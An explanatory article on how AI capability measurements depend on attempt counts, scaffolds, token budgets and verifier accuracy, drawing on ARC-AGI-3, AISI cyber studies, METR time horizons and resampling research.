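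If attempts are independent, *r*ₖ can't rise as *k* grows. By definition, (1 − *r*ₖ)ᵏ is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over tasks, so 1 − *r*ₖ is the *k*th root of that average. The highest failure rates dominate the average more as *k* increases, so *r*ₖ falls towards the success rate on the hardest task, which is zero if the model can't do that task at all.

The size of the fall doesn't show how the tasks differ. Here are two models that look nearly identical up to 100 attempts:

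| | 62.5% of tasks at *p* = 3.2%, the rest at 0 | One third of tasks at *p* = 5%, the rest at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2% | 2% |
| pass@100 | 60% | 59% |
| pass@1,000 | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Equivalent rate at *k* = 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.54% |

The first model has already solved every task it can, while the second will solve nearly all of them with more attempts. An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts could tell the models apart from the results for individual tasks, though not easily, because a task with a 0.5% success rate still has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts.

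In measurements by Yue and colleagues, the base model's pass@1 was 10.2% and its pass@256 was 69.1%, so its equivalent rate fell from 10.2% at one attempt to 0.46% at 256. For the model trained with 450 steps of RLVR, the equivalent rate fell from 28.3% to 0.40% over the same range. The drop is about 22-fold before training and 71-fold after it, which fits the view that training made the problems more unequal.

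The equivalent rate becomes meaningless once the model has solved every task, because a pass@k of 100% gives a rate of 100% whatever *k* is. A falling rate can also have causes other than the tasks, such as a faulty machine that spoils every attempt at some of them. A rate that rises by more than chance would explain is a clearer signal, because it means something is carrying over between attempts.

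### Scaffolds as word lists

Bonneau's complaint that results depend on the evaluator applies at least as strongly to AI. A better scaffold, like a better word list, can change the result greatly, so a score reported without the scaffold used is misleading.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The model scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and 100% with a "provider adapter" that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

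The same difference accounts for the earlier GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize explains that the standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000, so more spending can't explain the higher score. Extra reasoning didn't make up for the weaker scaffold either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

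A larger attempt budget could probably have made up for the standard scaffold's weaknesses on some games. But a poor scaffold can also act like a word list that leaves out some passwords, which no number of guesses will find. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a six-level game on which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed old context. If the standard scaffold discards information that a later level requires, the model's success rate on that level may be close to zero, and the guessing curve stays flat.

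According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a standard set-up without company-specific settings as the only fair way to compare models. Both are right, but about different questions. Like a fixed word list, a fixed scaffold makes comparisons repeatable but can favour one model over another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 leads Fable by 100% to 97.7% in ARC Prize's table of results.

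The standard scaffold matters less when evaluating a dangerous capability, because an attacker will use whatever scaffold works. An evaluator could therefore try several scaffolds and take the highest success rate for each task, much as password researchers take the lowest guess number from several attacks.

Reporting only the best result from several scaffolds tends to overstate the success rate when the results depend on chance. The password researchers mostly avoided this problem because their attacks made the same guesses in the same order each time, so guess numbers did not vary between runs. An AI success rate measured from a few attempts does vary. If two scaffolds both have a true success rate of 10% on a task, and the evaluator runs ten attempts with each and reports the better result, the reported rate will average 15%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on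 one set of attempts and measuring its success rate on another.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An agent can learn between attempts by keeping notes on what failed, which moves it from drawing with replacement towards working down a list. In the example with three ways into a network, an agent that samples from *p* needs 3 attempts on average without notes, but only 1.20 if it never repeats a way that failed. Switching to the best memoryless sampling helps less, reducing the average to 1.82. Faisal mentions a prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 method by Alexis Fox and co-authors that gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code.

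Remembering failures helps less when the right approach can fail through bad luck or clumsy execution. A wrong password will never work, but an agent may pick the right vulnerability and botch the exploit. Press models this as a search in which the searcher may look in the right place and miss the target. If the right way into the network works half the time, the best plan with perfect notes takes 2.72 attempts on average, because it has to retry ways that failed. The best memoryless sampling takes 3.64, which is 34% more, compared with 64% more when the right way always works. An agent that crossed off each way after a single failure would do worse than either, since it would never get into half of the networks.

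AI models' attempts also differ in length, whereas every guess against a given hash takes about the same amount of work. One attempt on a cyber range might stop after a million tokens and another after 100 million. Two models with the same pass@10 can therefore require very different amounts of computation, which a curve plotted against attempts alone doesn't show.

The tasks are different too. Bonneau's 70 million accounts belonged to real users, so breaking half of them would have meant breaking into half of the accounts active at the time. People write or select benchmark tasks, often because the tasks are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, so a pass@100 of 60% doesn't mean that the model could break into 60% of companies with 100 attempts at each. Selection also affects the curve's shape, because an evaluator who drops the tasks that no model solves will get a steeper curve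 that keeps rising for longer.

Finally, nobody knows the ideal attacker's curve for an AI model. For passwords, the best order of guesses follows from how popular each password is, and a large enough sample gives upper and lower bounds on the curve. Nobody has a comparable list of every scaffold, prompt and sampling method that an attacker might use with a model. A measured curve shows about how well an attacker could do with the same set-up and budget, but it puts no upper bound on what another set-up might achieve. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, and the earlier results would not have revealed that such a large gain was possible.

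## Measured capability as a function of compute

Differences in attempt length can change which of two models looks stronger. Suppose model A solves a task in 20% of attempts of 10 million tokens each, and model B solves it in 8% of attempts of 1 million tokens each. B can make ten attempts with the tokens that A uses for one. If those attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%, compared with 20% for A.

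| Allowance for each model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 8% |
| Ten attempts | 89% | 57% |
| 10 million tokens | 20% | 57% |
| 100 million tokens | 89% | 99.98% |

A is ahead when both get the same number of attempts, but B overtakes it when both get the same number of tokens. B's lead is useful only to someone who can tell which of its attempts worked. The figures also don't show how well B would do in a single attempt of 10 million tokens. Its success rate might stay at 8% if it gets stuck early and never recovers, or it might exceed 57%.

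### What each unit hides

| Unit | What equal numbers can hide |
|---|---|
| Attempts | One attempt may run a hundred times as long as another |
| Turns | Later turns use more tokens, because the agent rereads a longer record |
| Tokens | A token takes more computation on a large model than on a small one |
| Operations | They leave out human labour and anything else the attack requires |
| Dollars | Prices change while the model stays the same |
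| Hours | Ten parallel attempts can take no longer than one |

Counting turns can greatly distort measures of compute. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, stop agents after 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these limits into tokens and got about 473,000 for 50 turns and 16 million for 250, or 34 times the tokens for five times the turns. An agent usually sends its whole record back to the model at every turn, so if each turn adds a similar amount of text, total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns.

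AISI counts every token the model reads and writes, while some evaluators count only the tokens it writes. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort increased its median output from 90 to 122 tokens per turn, but the average cost of a run fell from $11.80 to $10.00. Output per turn did not track cost because cost also depends on the number of turns and how much text the model reads.

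Measuring compute in operations would put models of different sizes on one scale. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses ten times as many parameters needs about ten times the computation for the same text. But companies rarely publish how many parameters their leading models use.

Dollars are the closest measure of what limits an attacker, and they can combine different expenses, such as experiments and labour. METR (2026) therefore uses them for its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent, since both approaches require paying for experiments but only one requires paying for labour. Elapsed time matters if defenders might notice an intrusion, but in a benchmark it partly reflects server speed. Terminal-Bench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3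 hours per task, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure.

Readers often can't convert one unit into another because publications omit the token or time limits. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used and found that 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

### How to draw a capability curve

A capability curve plots measured success against the compute allowed. It doesn't require separate runs at each budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave every run on a benchmark the same large cap and recorded κᵢ, the number of tokens at which run *i* first reached its best score, *s*ᵢ. On a task with no partial credit, *s*ᵢ is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that never does. At a budget of *t* tokens, the run contributes

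*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs. Suppose an evaluator makes five runs with a cap of 50 million tokens. Four of them succeed, after 0.8, 3, 9 and 40 million tokens, and one never does. The curve then stands at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million, 60% for 10 million and 80% for 50 million.

A curve that counts each success at every larger budget can never fall, so it can't show the performance lost when a model finds a correct answer and then abandons it.

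The success rate partway through a long run may also differ from the rate the model would achieve if given only that budget from the start. METR (2026) notes that the two agree only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 1 million tokens may try a quick attack immediately, while one that has 50 million may spend the first million exploring. A curve drawn from the long runs would then understate success at small budgets and exaggerate the benefit of large ones. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

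METR also describes several ways to reduce a curve to one number. An evaluator can give the score at a fixed budget, the score at which the curve levels off, or the spending needed to reach a chosen score. If one model's curve starts higher and another's ends higher, the ranking depends on which number the evaluator picks. The last two may not exist, because some curves never level off and some models never reach the chosen score.

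### AISI's cyber studies

In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each tested models from before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their earlier work so they could keep working. The recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

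About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved with between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average success rate can rise by much less than 8 points over that range. If a model solves each of those tasks in one attempt out of ten, they add 0.8 points to its average. The 8% figure matters more for finding out what a model can do at all.

Average success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. At that rate, the budget needed for further gains grows quickly. AISI's hypothetical model, with 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, gains 5.4 points per doubling and would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60% if the trend continued. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it can't say how much of the improvement comes from the scaffold.

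The cyber ranges test longer attacks. In their AISI study, Folkerts and colleagues found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens. They scored The Last Ones by how many of its 32 steps a model completed, so scores can rise even if no run finishes the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI thinks performance would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

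McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed data from five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at that budget. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got as far as it could, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the same two explanations for flat curves in general. Easy tasks leave little room for improvement, and on uniformly hard ones the model rarely reaches a correct solution.

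### Gains on seven benchmarks

To see whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. They also reused AISI's data from 71 short cyber tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and from The Last Ones.

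FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert academic questions, and HealthBench contains requests for medical advice, with a grader scoring the responses against doctors' criteria. The table shows the average gain from the usual published budget (or the top of its range) to the largest budget tested. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

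| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

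Scores rose more per tenfold increase in budget on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam. The total gain on Terminal-Bench was much smaller, but its budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 78 for the exam. The Terminal-Bench rate is a rough estimate from this small increase and may not hold over larger ones. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it is based on 12 tasks and the gains varied greatly between models.

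The starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's summary of this work. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, whereas the table shows gains of at most 1.3 points. Published evaluations of Terminal-Bench allow about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. AISI's comparison starts near the bottom of this range and the table's starts at the top, and most of the improvement happens in between. An evaluator who uses a 15-minute time limit on Terminal-Bench may therefore miss a good deal of this improvement, while one who allows three hours misses less.

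### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at how much it rose over the last doubling of the budget. If *y* is the score, they calculated

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, measured at the end of the curve. They treated anything below 1 as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat if it gains less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

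This test is sensitive when samples are small. On FrontierMath, each model had only 60 runs with feedback and 60 without. One late success among 60 adds 1.7 points to the curve and gives *g* = 5.5, which is enough to classify the model as still improving. On the benchmarks with 100 tasks, two late successes are enough. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by almost exactly 1 point per tenfold increase on average, which may be why the researchers found no clear pattern in which models levelled off there.

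By this rule, all six models on Terminal-Bench were still improving at the cap, as were all ten on the short cyber tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. No model levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before the usual 64,000 tokens.

HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens not helping, since all six models levelled off within 16,000. The curve counts a run as zero until it reaches its final best score, so even tiny late improvements would appear as large late gains, which makes the levelling off more convincing. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no code to run.

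Even so, the HealthBench results don't show what models would achieve if they used 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run once the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and nearly every HealthBench run ended this way, long before the tokens ran out. The models might do better with a scaffold that pushed them to consult sources or start again.

METR (2026) also found little benefit from a larger token budget on software tasks. It first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, with 8 million tokens per run. Performance hadn't clearly levelled off at that limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. In preliminary results, the length of task the model could handle barely changed.

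A curve that is still rising at the cap doesn't guarantee that a higher cap will help. METR's scaffold told the agent how many tokens it had left, and an agent may pace itself accordingly or rush to submit as its budget runs out. Either behavior would make success rise near the cap, wherever the evaluator set it. The safest check is to rerun the model with a higher cap, as METR did.

### What newer models gain from larger budgets

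A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves additional tasks, uses fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks that older models sometimes solved. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed. Both are measured only on tasks within reach.

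They then estimated how each quantity changed from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Share of tasks within reach | Tokens to solve a task | Success rate on tasks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |
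| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 49% fewer | no clear change |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improved mainly through reach and reliability, but these are hard to separate with so few runs. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has an 8% chance of at least two successes in five runs. If its success rate rises to 50%, that chance rises to 81%. The task would then usually appear newly within reach, even though the older model could solve it occasionally.

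The efficiency figures have a different bias. Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so their average efficiency may be understated. Comparing models only on the 27 cyber tasks that all of them could solve removes this bias, and on those tasks the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

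AISI also says that newer models gain more from each increase in the budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports no consistent trend in the gain per token. In its data, performance levelled off for models from every period, but the largest budget that still helped kept growing over time. Both findings can be right, since in the data of McFadyen and colleagues, newer models' curves were clearly steeper on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but hardly or not at all steeper on the other three benchmarks.

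### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or split them among several. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that a run solves a given task within *t* tokens. One run with the whole budget *B* fails with probability 1 − *F*(*B*). If the evaluator splits the budget among *k* independent runs, they all fail with probability

(1 − *F*(*B*/*k*))ᵏ

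and splitting is better if this is the smaller number.

The choice between splitting the budget across several runs and spending it all on one makes no difference if a run that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in its next thousand tokens. Then 1 − *F*(*t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*) for some constant λ, and both arrangements fail with probability *e*^(−λ*B*). Splitting is better if the chance falls as the run continues, because the model has committed itself to a bad idea, while a single run is better if the chance rises because each step builds on earlier ones.

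McFadyen and colleagues cut their runs off at a tenth of the budget to compare ten short runs with one long run on the same total budget. The table shows the six models' average success rate at each benchmark's cap, and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs of a tenth the length | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
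| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, an agent works in a persistent environment and needs time to set things up. Splitting the token budget across ten runs beat using it all on one run only when the total was near the cap. Each of the ten runs then had 0.5 to 1 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, about 1 million on FrontierMath and 2 to 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro. At smaller budgets, each of the ten runs was too short.

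The large gain on HealthBench is less trustworthy than the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the AI grader made almost no errors in the tested model's favour. On HealthBench, a run counted as a success if it scored above 0.38, but the grader's scores were often off by 0.2 or more in either direction. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because they are symmetrical. That is true of an average score, but when one success in ten runs is enough, a single score that is too high can turn a failure into a success.

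On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The smaller benefit may be partly because newer models already solve more tasks in one run, which leaves fewer for further runs to solve. But this can't explain why some models did worse. Those models must have solved some tasks late in a long run that they couldn't solve with a tenth of the tokens.

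Other experiments also found a limited advantage for long runs. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared long runs with parallel attempts on competitive programming problems. With 160,000 tokens, a model that kept refining its solution reached about 49% accuracy, compared with 45% for solutions written in parallel. The parallel attempts finished sooner, and combining the two approaches gave the best results.

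*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents' solutions kept improving throughout this range, but by the largest budgets they were no longer improving faster than independent sampling would. This would be expected if the chance of further progress rises early in a run and falls later. In that case, the best plan would be several runs, each long enough to get past the slow start.

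### Smooth curves from abrupt successes

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, an AISI follow-up by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, found that in two agent evaluations, successful runs on any one task tend to use similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The curve for that task is S-shaped, with little success below a certain budget and little further gain above it. The steady rise in AISI's curves therefore does not necessarily mean that a model gets gradually better at each task as its budget grows.

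Such curves can add up to a straight line. Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks, and a model needs about 1 million tokens to solve the first, 2 million for the second, 4 million for the third and so on, up to 128 million for the eighth. Each doubling of the budget then adds one solved task, or 12.5 percentage points. The average score rises steadily when plotted against the logarithm of the budget, even though the model goes from failure to success on each task within a narrow range of budgets. That narrow range is also why many short runs can't always replace a long one, as on The Last Ones.

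Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, would reserve the term "inference scaling" for spending more on the same task. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more because the task is larger. A person who takes on a job ten times as long does about ten times as much work. If an AI agent's token use grows at the same rate, its cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost, and the larger budget reflects only the larger task. A benchmark's average curve mixes the two effects, because a larger budget gives the model more chances on short tasks and also makes long ones possible.

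### Time horizons depend on the budget

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a chosen probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Evaluators estimate that time for each task, fit a curve of the model's success rate against it, and read the time horizon off the curve.

AISI caps its standard measurements at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. With that cap, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

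Larger budgets raise measured capability and steepen its trend over time. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that appeared to double every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

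A fixed token cap hides more of a stronger model's capability than a weaker one's, because longer tasks need more tokens. Suppose models need a million tokens for each hour that a task would take a person, and three successive models have the skill for tasks of up to 1, 4 and 16 hours. With 50 million tokens, an evaluator would measure all of this progress. With 2.5 million, the models would appear to manage 1, 2.5 and 2.5 hours. The trend would look flatter than it is, and the improvement from the second model to the third would disappear.

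AISI's data support the assumption behind this example. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed. This minimum rose with the time a human takes to do the task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needed five to ten times the tokens. AISI also gives figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted power implies, so they are only orders of magnitude.

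The rule has exceptions. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of its cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under that cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it. These results seem inconsistent with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens. That figure may describe a trend fitted through several models, and failures on some shorter tasks can also lower a model's horizon.

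The 14-hour estimate at 50 million tokens is even less certain, because the longest task in the collection takes only 12 hours. AISI had earlier said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons at all. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the fitted curve.

An 80% horizon also depends on results for much harder tasks. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, which are fitted to all the tasks at once. If a model improves on tasks it solves only 20% of the time, the fitted curve can become flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. A larger token budget can produce this kind of improvement, since its first effect is often a few successes on the longest tasks.

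### Comparisons at matched compute

Matching budgets can overturn a conclusion about which scaffold is better. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared a plain web-browsing agent with agents that save skills or memories from earlier tasks, counting every token, including those the extra modules used. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models tested, and it also used the fewest tokens with two of them. Counting only the main agent's tokens would have understated how many tokens the agents with modules used.

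A comparison at one matched budget can still mislead if the curves cross. Model B in the opening example leads at 10 million tokens, but model A might lead with unlimited attempts of 10 million tokens each, or at an untested budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore compare generations across a wide range of budgets, using the same scaffold and rules.

Measuring a whole curve precisely takes many runs. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies curves of accuracy against the number of answers a model samples for a verifier to choose from. An evaluator who picks the best budget after seeing the whole curve may be picking a lucky point, so the margin of error has to hold at every point at once. With a standard method and 100 questions, guaranteeing a margin of about 3 percentage points either way at 64 budgets takes 192,000 answers. Many of those answers are unnecessary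 if the evaluator only cares about those 100 questions, because most of the variation comes from differences between questions.

A single agent run can take 50 million tokens, which makes very large numbers of attempts too expensive. Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation made 5 runs on each of 107 tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens per run, or up to about 27 billion tokens per model. They could also distinguish successive generations of models by fitting curves to just 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in all. But they couldn't reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to know.

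## Whether the searcher can recognise a success

If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one correct result 63% of the time. But a searcher who can't tell the results apart and submits one at random will still be right only 1% of the time, however many he collects. His chance of success is a product of two probabilities:

P(correct submission) = P(a correct result appears) × P(it is chosen, given that it appears)

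Here the chance that a correct result appears is 63%, and the chance that he then chooses it is only 1.6%.

Pass@k, which researchers also call coverage, measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals the searcher's chance of success only if the searcher has a perfect verifier. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, which rarely exists in practice. Even unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, can miss unusual cases.

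Without a perfect verifier, the searcher needs another way to choose among answers. In best-of-n, he often uses a reward model, a model trained to predict how good an answer is, and submits the answer with the highest score. He can also ask the model to check its own work, but the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep the model from noticing it.

A majority vote submits the most common answer, so it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With more attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote more often, so the searcher's success rate falls from 20% towards zero, while pass@k rises towards 100%.

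### A verifier that wrongly accepts some results

Suppose the model is right in 1% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct result but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier will accept about 100 correct results and 99 wrong ones. A searcher who submits the first accepted result will therefore be right at most about half the time, no matter how many attempts they make.

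Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the single-attempt success rate, *t* the share of correct results that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong results that it accepts. An attempt produces a correct, accepted result with probability *a* = *tp*, and an accepted result of either kind with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance that *n* attempts produce anything acceptable is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and an accepted result is correct with probability *a*/*s*. So

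P(correct submission) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, this levels off at *a*/*s*. The table shows the result for a model that is right 1% of the time and a verifier that accepts every correct result.

| Attempts | Perfect verifier (pass@k) | Accepts 0.1% of wrong results | Accepts 1% | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 9.2% |
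| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 9.2% |

With the worst of these verifiers, the last 900 attempts add practically nothing.

A verifier that works well when successes are common can be useless when they are rare. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong results. If the model is right half the time, up to 99% of the accepted results will be correct, but if it is right once in 10,000 attempts, at most 1% will be. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, describe the same problem in AI systems that search for new knowledge and retrain on the results that pass a check. As the easy discoveries run out, the false-positive rate has to keep falling, or invalid results will accumulate faster than genuine ones. They call this the "contamination trap".

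Rejecting correct results does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejects half of the correct results but never accepts a wrong one, the searcher needs about twice as many attempts but can still bring the chance of success as close to 100% as he likes.

### What resampling achieved in 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much repeated attempts can achieve with a good verifier. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The benchmark's own tests decided whether a fix counted, so 56% is the success rate for a programmer who has those tests and can use them to identify a working fix.

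The researchers also used 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset whose answers they could check automatically only against the answer key. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick out the right answers with a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

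A vote can't select an answer that appears once in a thousand samples, but a reward model might have done so. When Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to school mathematics problems, more than 90% contained sound reasoning, as did most of the solutions to problems that the model rarely solved. The reward model could therefore have used the reasoning to identify correct solutions, but it failed to do so.

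The software tests had faults too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave inconsistent results for the same fix. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the harm done by tests that pass incorrect programs. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of short programming problems as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models couldn't match a single GPT-4o attempt however many attempts they made.

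They also found that extra attempts can do harm if submitting a wrong program carries a penalty. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. These results do not include the price of computation.

More attempts become harmful because the model solves the easy tasks early and is left with the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the search stops at the first acceptance. With these figures, the search ends as follows:

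| Attempt | Search ends here with a correct program | Search ends here with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

If a wrong program costs as much as a correct one earns, the searcher should stop after two attempts.

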